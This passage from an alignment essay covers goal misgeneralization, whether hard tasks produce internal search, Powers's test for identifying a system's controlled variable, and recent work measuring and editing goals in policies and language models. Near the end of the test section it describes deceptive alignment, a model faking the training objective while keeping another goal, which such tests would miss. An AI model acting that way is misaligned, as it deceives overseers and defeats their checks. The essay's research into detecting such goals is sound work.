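Langosco, Koch and colleagues later gave the first empirical demonstrations of this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where trained agents keep their abilities in new circumstances but pursue the wrong goal. Such an agent might still avoid obstacles skilfully on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of ability, which they illustrate with a game-playing agent whose visual input they corrupted by changing the contrast. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem without the 2019 paper's assumptions about internal structure and adds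 examples from outside reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### Do hard tasks produce search?

The lander's task is easy, and Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as tasks become more varied. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. In a more varied environment, training can't provide a good response to every situation in advance, but a network that searches can work one out when the situation arises.

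They illustrate this with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the range of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Giving the network a search routine that adds x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits. The total for each situation is then:

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best value of x is 5, which gives 1,002.5 bits per situation, barely more than the 1,000 available without search. With 200 situations, the best value of x is 100. The search routine then uses the whole budget, but it provides 100 bits per situation instead of 50.

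Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For a feedback system, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. Cruise control handles many different hills and headwinds with a single rule because the rule responds to the error in speed, whatever its cause. Variety of this kind does not make training more likely to produce search. The argument is stronger for chess or Sokoban, where a new position can require a new sequence of moves.

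Their other main argument is that training tends to favour simple networks, and a routine that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of every turn in one long maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that search takes up computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy, and that training's preference for simplicity is too weak to make up for this. The essay allows that training might still select for control, "even hierarchical control".

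Hubinger and colleagues predicted that penalising a network's running time would discourage mesa-optimizers. Training would then do more of the computation in advance, like the engineer who labels the robot's grid. They also suggested that restricting each system to narrow tasks would make search less likely. Neither measure would rule out a policy like Demski's missile, because a formula takes little computation to run, and the lander went wrong on a task that was already narrow.

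One commenter on Barnett's post asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of rules would have worked as well. The best evidence from trained networks is the planning found in those that play Sokoban and chess. It supports the prediction that some tasks lead a network to plan internally, but these networks search only in a weak sense.

Reasoning models have weakened the argument that search takes too much computation. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization to be more likely in networks that can save intermediate results and keep computing. Written reasoning gives a model both abilities, and developers now deliberately pay for the extra computation. Some of these models search in their text, although many of their reasoning traces contain only one answer.

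Written search is hard to place in the old dispute because the candidates are in the text, outside the network's weights, so it's debatable whether the search is internal. The choice of goal may also come from learned rules that no search evaluates. For example, a model with the lander's fault could write out an excellent comparison of routes to the red crater without checking whether the red crater is the right destination.

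The case that demanding tasks require a network to have a world model is stronger. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent must contain predictive information about its environment if it does well on average across a suitable family of prediction tasks. In these tasks, the agent bets on whether an action will lead to a certain result more than k times in n attempts.

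Suppose one side of a bet has a 75% chance of winning. If the agent's chance of success is 5% below the best possible, it can choose the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time. Someone who records its choices for every value of k can therefore estimate how often the action produces the result. The estimate becomes more accurate as n grows. When n is 1, the agent doesn't need an accurate model, and a fixed rule may be enough.

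Nayebi's theorems don't require an agent to compare plans, so one could satisfy them with a model and a formula, as Demski's missile might. They also guarantee only that an agent makes the distinctions its tasks test, and the lander's training never required it to distinguish a pad from red ground.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

An inspector who looked only for a search routine would find nothing wrong with the lander. Its goal consists of a perceptual signal and the value to which the policy brings that signal, and in a large network both might be spread over many components. Powers proposed a way to identify such a goal from outside, the test for the controlled variable. It works as follows:

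1. Guess which variable the system is controlling.
2. Predict how much a disturbance would change that variable if the system did nothing about it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, reject the guess.
4. If it changes much less, check that the system's own actions cancelled the disturbance and that the system can sense the variable.
5. Try further disturbances that affect the guessed variable differently from similar ones.

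The last step matters because two variables often change together. In MindReadings' online demonstration *Just Following Instructions*, people adjust the size of a target disk that appears among other disks. As long as the other disks stay the same, people seem to be controlling the target's size. When the other disks vary, people are clearly controlling the relationship between those disks and the target.

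Suppose the lander hovers over its pad, and a tester moves the red paint 5 metres to the right but leaves the flags in place. If the lander did nothing, it would now be 5 metres from the red ground. Instead it follows the paint until the distance is 0.2 metres, so it has cancelled 96% of the change. It has also moved 4.8 metres away from the midpoint between the flags, which a lander that controlled its position relative to the flags would not have done. Other disturbances can check this result:

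| Disturbance | If the lander controls its distance from red | If it controls its distance from the flags |
|---|---|---|
| A push moves the lander 2 metres left | It returns | It returns |
| The paint moves 5 metres right | It follows the paint | It stays |
| The flags move 5 metres right | It stays | It follows the flags |
| The camera picture loses its colour | It stops correcting | It keeps correcting |

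The push alone could not have distinguished the two guesses, because both predict the same response. Even the whole table doesn't prove that redness is the controlled variable, because the lander might be responding to the most vividly coloured patch of ground. The tester would need a vivid blue patch to find out.

The test answers Hubinger and colleagues' objection that one can attribute an objective to anything. A bottle cap fails the test because it does nothing to keep the water in if someone drills a hole in the bottle. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push, but it fails at step 4 because the slope brings it back and the marble senses nothing. A missile, a thermostat and a chess program can all pass, whether or not they search.

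However, the test shows only what a system is controlling at the time. Control units in imagination mode are disconnected from the muscles, so they don't counteract real-world disturbances to their variables. A lander that was holding its altitude while planning a trip to the crater would appear to have altitude as its only goal.

Detours cause a milder version of the same problem. A robot following a wall moves away from its goal for a while, and a Sokoban player may push a box away from its target. During that time, neither opposes a disturbance that increases the distance. The tester can deal with this by waiting for the final outcome, but only if the detour is short enough.

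The worst case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to behave as if it shared the training objective while keeping a different one. The model would oppose disturbances to its training score, so the test would correctly show that it was controlling that score, but would not show what it would do once training ended.

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski thought a controller without search might be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned betrayal. But the later *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that a model without search can still keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to plan. Such a model could improve its training score by learning more about the world, without its goal moving closer to the intended one.

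### Measuring and changing goals inside policies

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness in a way that overlaps with Powers's test. It compares an agent's performance with what the agent could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent uses them fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. If random play would build a tower of 2 blocks, the agent's abilities would allow 10, and it builds 8, its score is 0.75. This separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill, but the experimenter has to supply the goal. The lander would score badly on reaching blue pads, and you couldn't tell from the score that it was pursuing red ground instead.

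*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test. It changes the agent's environment in controlled ways, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and probes its internal signals.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and finds problems with judging goals either by behaviour or by mechanism. Part of this criticism applies to Powers's test, since a tester has to think of a variable before testing it, and two descriptions of a goal may fit every disturbance tried so far. But the result of a given trial, such as whether the lander follows the paint, doesn't depend on the observer.

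Other researchers try to change what a trained policy does by editing its internal activity, without retraining it. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) reports the first demonstration of this on learned robot policies. The edits had to preserve activity related to the robot's own motion, or they led to movements the robot couldn't physically make. One would expect this if the policy stored facts about its body separately from the behaviour the edits were meant to change.

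*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains an editor to choose when and how to make such edits while the robots are moving. Each edit affects what the robots do and therefore what they sense next, so the editor works in a feedback loop, much as a higher unit adjusts the units below it. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a simpler policy that learned only to reach a goal on a grid with two routes. After training, the method adds fixed amounts to the activity in two layers to make the policy prefer one route.

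An edit that makes a policy take a new route may have changed its goal, or may merely have pushed its output to one side. Powers's test could distinguish the two. If the edit changed a reference signal, the policy should return to the new route after someone pushes it off.

Results for language models are less encouraging. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines a model's internal activity during the last few tokens of reasoning before it chooses an action. A readout of this activity predicted how strongly the model favoured one action over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline that used length. But editing the activity to produce a particular action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random edits of equal size.

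The paper cautions that the model might still use this information in a way the edits didn't affect. Changing the written reasoning, by contrast, strongly affected the action. If a model plans in text, a tester can therefore disturb the plan, for example by adding that the route to the goal is closed, and see whether the model looks for another route to the same goal.
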